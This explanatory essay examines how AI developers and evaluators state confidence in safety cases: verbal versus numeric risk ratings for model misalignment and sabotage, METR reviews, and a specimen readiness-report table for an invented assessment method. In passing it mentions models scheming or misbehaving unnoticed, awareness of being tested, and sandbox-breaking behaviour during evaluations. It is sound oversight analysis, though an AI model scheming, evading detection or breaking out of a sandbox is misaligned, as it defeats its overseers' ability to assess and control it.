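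DeepMind's paper states its conclusion at two strengths. The abstract calls the models "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, but the diagram of the argument states that the model "could not" cause severe harm. A decision-maker who saw only the diagram would be more confident than the abstract supports.

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models on a verbal scale. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic called it "very low, but higher than for previous models", which kept the main rating at "very low" even though the risk had risen.

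The summary of the document on Claude Mythos 5 then gave the rating as "low", until Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" in June to match the detailed section. In August, the company raised the rating itself to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating in September. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security (November 2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that this model also got "low".

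Anthropic explained that the August change reflected increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Uncertainty can reasonably raise a risk rating, as it does in the earlier formula for overall risk, but readers can't tell from a one-word rating how much of a change comes from increased danger and how much from increased uncertainty.

The August report also doesn't give all the numbers needed to calculate the expected harm. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains that Anthropic divides the expected harm into several terms and splits each into three factors to be multiplied together, but describes most of the factors in words such as "low" or "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied.

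The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good example. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely". Of the four supporting claims, two are worded as "unlikely" and two as only "somewhat unlikely".

This can be sound reasoning if the four lines of evidence are independent. Suppose the probability starts at 50%, and each of the two weaker lines alone would reduce it to 30% and each of the two stronger lines to 15%. If they are independent, all four together reduce it to about 0.6%. But the blog post notes that many of the report's claims rely on the same assumption, that models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without the company noticing. If all four lines depended entirely on that assumption, the probability might not be much below 15%.

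METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. So two organisations can agree that a risk is low and still disagree about whether a rule for action applies.

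In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Using both words is more informative than using one, because it separates how likely METR thinks this capability is from how sure METR is of that judgment.

Anthropic's terms for these reviews varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and the reviewers call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact it, but made no redactions. For the review on automated research, METR saw extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The Mythos 5.2 evaluation was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

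### Words or numbers

Verbal ratings have some advantages. Few people mistake "low" for a measurement, and the change from "very low" to "low" showed the public which way Anthropic's view had moved. Words also discourage readers from calculating with guessed figures. The DeepMind reviewers usefully warned that their categories indicate the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the claim.

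The main disadvantage of a verbal rating is that nobody can check it against outcomes. Suppose a company rates the risk of 100 releases as "low", and three of them cause serious harm. Critics say the ratings were wrong, and the company replies that three in 100 is low. It could not give that reply if it had said "below 1 in 1,000". If the releases were independent and each had a risk of 1 in 1,000, three or more out of 100 would cause serious harm less than once in 6,000 sets of 100 releases.

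A dictionary that assigns a probability range to each term would help, but existing ones may be too coarse for catastrophes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability up to 1%. It could describe both a release with a 1% chance of catastrophe and one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

A developer should therefore give a word, a range, a period and a reason. For example, it could write, "Low, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 over six months, mainly because we don't know how the model behaves outside tests." The reason matters because readers have to adjust for it, and as cheema pointed out about test awareness, they can't do that unless the developer estimates its effect.

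Even a wide range can settle a decision if all of it lies on one side of the threshold. A developer that can't defend any range should say so, because its decision rule then can't depend on a number.

### What a readiness report should contain

Graydon and Holloway summarised all twelve methods in a one-page table, which is a good model. For each method, the table gives the underlying theory and purpose, and shows whether there was any empirical assessment, whether they could reproduce the example, and whether they found a counterexample. A reader can quickly see that ten of the twelve had no empirical assessment.

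However, a hurried reader can mistake a cross under "counterexamples found" in the table for a pass. Three methods have a cross because their papers contained too little for Graydon and Holloway to test. A readiness report should therefore state which counterexamples the assessor looked for as well as which ones they found.

An organisation that wants to use a method also needs to know when the verdict expires. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers keep developing until they retire the system, and criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. DeepMind's case was limited to immediate successors of the model within four months, but its reviewers objected that this limit was informal and had no measurable criteria.

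A verdict needs more than a date, because one of its assumptions may turn out to have been false all along. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in filtering that ended in April 2026. Any verdict from that period that assumed the filters were always on would have needed correction as soon as someone discovered the gap.

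The specimen below is for Keystone, an invented method that a company wants the hospital to use on the message sorter's safety case.

| Entry | Keystone |
|---|---|
| Claim | Assessors who use Keystone on safety cases for message sorters make less harmful release mistakes than assessors who use only a checklist |
| Proposed decision rule | Release if the score is above 98% |
| Version and scope | Version 2.1 with default weights, for sorters of messages in English |
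| Evidence | Two groups judged the same 30 safety cases, 15 of them with a planted flaw. The Keystone group stopped 11 flawed cases and 4 sound ones, and the checklist group stopped 10 and 3. Two assessors' scores for the same case typically differed by 9 points. Of 40 low-scoring claims, 12 had real problems, compared with 3 of 40 picked at random. Nobody has followed up released systems |
| Examples reproduced | Two of three. The company did not supply the inputs for the third |
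| Counterexamples sought | Nine kinds of extreme case, including a refuted claim and evidence counted twice |
| Counterexamples found | (1) With nine patient groups at 99% and one at 5%, the score for "safe for every group" is 89.6%. (2) Submitting the same test report twice raises confidence in a claim from 90% to 99% |
| Company's replies | (1) Reviewers would reject a claim at 5%. (2) The company accepts this fault and plans to correct it in version 2.2 |
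| Untested conditions | Messages about children, safety cases with more than 200 claims, assessors working to a tight deadline |
| Permitted role | Prompt for further investigation. Any claim below 90% gets a second check, and a high score never cancels a check |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or immediately if the version or weights change or a high-scoring claim proves false |
| Conflicts of interest | The company paid for the trial and planted the flaws. The assessor has no financial tie to the company |

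The trial is weak evidence for the company's claim. If releasing an unsafe sorter is 50 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the Keystone group's mistakes add up to a loss of 204 (4 × 50 + 4) and the checklist group's to 253 (5 × 50 + 3). Keystone's advantage comes entirely from its users stopping one more flawed case, which could easily be luck.

The 9-point difference between assessors rules out the proposed threshold, because a safety case that one scores at 99% may get 90% from another. The second counterexample is just as serious, because the company could get a claim past 98% by submitting the same report twice.

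The comparison of low-scoring claims with random ones is enough to justify the modest role. If the scores were meaningless, an advantage at least as large as 12 to 3 would occur about 1% of the time. If someone other than the company ran a larger trial of a corrected version, the results could move Keystone up a step.

### Presenting the verdict to decision-makers

The executive or official who decides may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues (2025) recommend a diagram that separately shows at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the confidence figure. In their example, the confidence figure is low, and they expect the decision-maker to ask why. The decision-maker might not ask if everything were combined into one overall grade.

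One suggestion is to add a "sentencing statement", an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which the assessor gives a judgement in plain words and says which doubts they explored and what evidence could have proved that judgement wrong.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety. Patients are more likely to accept a drug when told of a 90% chance of no side effects than when told of a 10% chance of some. Following this advice, the hospital would write "a 2% chance that the sorter is unsafe" instead of "98% confidence that it is safe". But this wording encourages delay, and delaying a safe sorter also does harm, so it would be fairer to give both figures.

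These recommendations come mostly from research in other fields. Barrett and colleagues don't report testing their diagram, and they say that such visuals need formal evaluation, including a randomised trial. The people who designed the diagram should not take part in the feedback rounds. The hospital could run a small version of such a trial by giving half of its managers the diagram and half a plain percentage, then asking both groups what they would decide and why.

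A decision-maker may not understand even a clear presentation. In their 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a statement arguing that they understand enough to decide. Decision-makers would have to show that they can explain the safety case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise their view. They would also list what they don't grasp and say whether it matters. The researchers devised tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

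In the meantime, the hospital can ask simpler questions, such as what the executive would do if the score fell from 99% to 95%, and what finding would make them ignore the score altogether. An executive who can't answer should not base the decision on the score, even if the evidence supports using the method for this purpose.

### The external audits due by the end of 2026

Outside checks of AI companies may soon become more common. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

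These audits may not cover the methods behind confidence figures. An auditor of internal controls could confirm that a company followed its own procedure for rating a risk as "low" without testing whether the procedure gives accurate ratings. Regulators and customers who want to rely on an audit should ask whether the auditor tested the procedure's accuracy or only the company's compliance with it, what information the company withheld, and whether the company could edit the findings.
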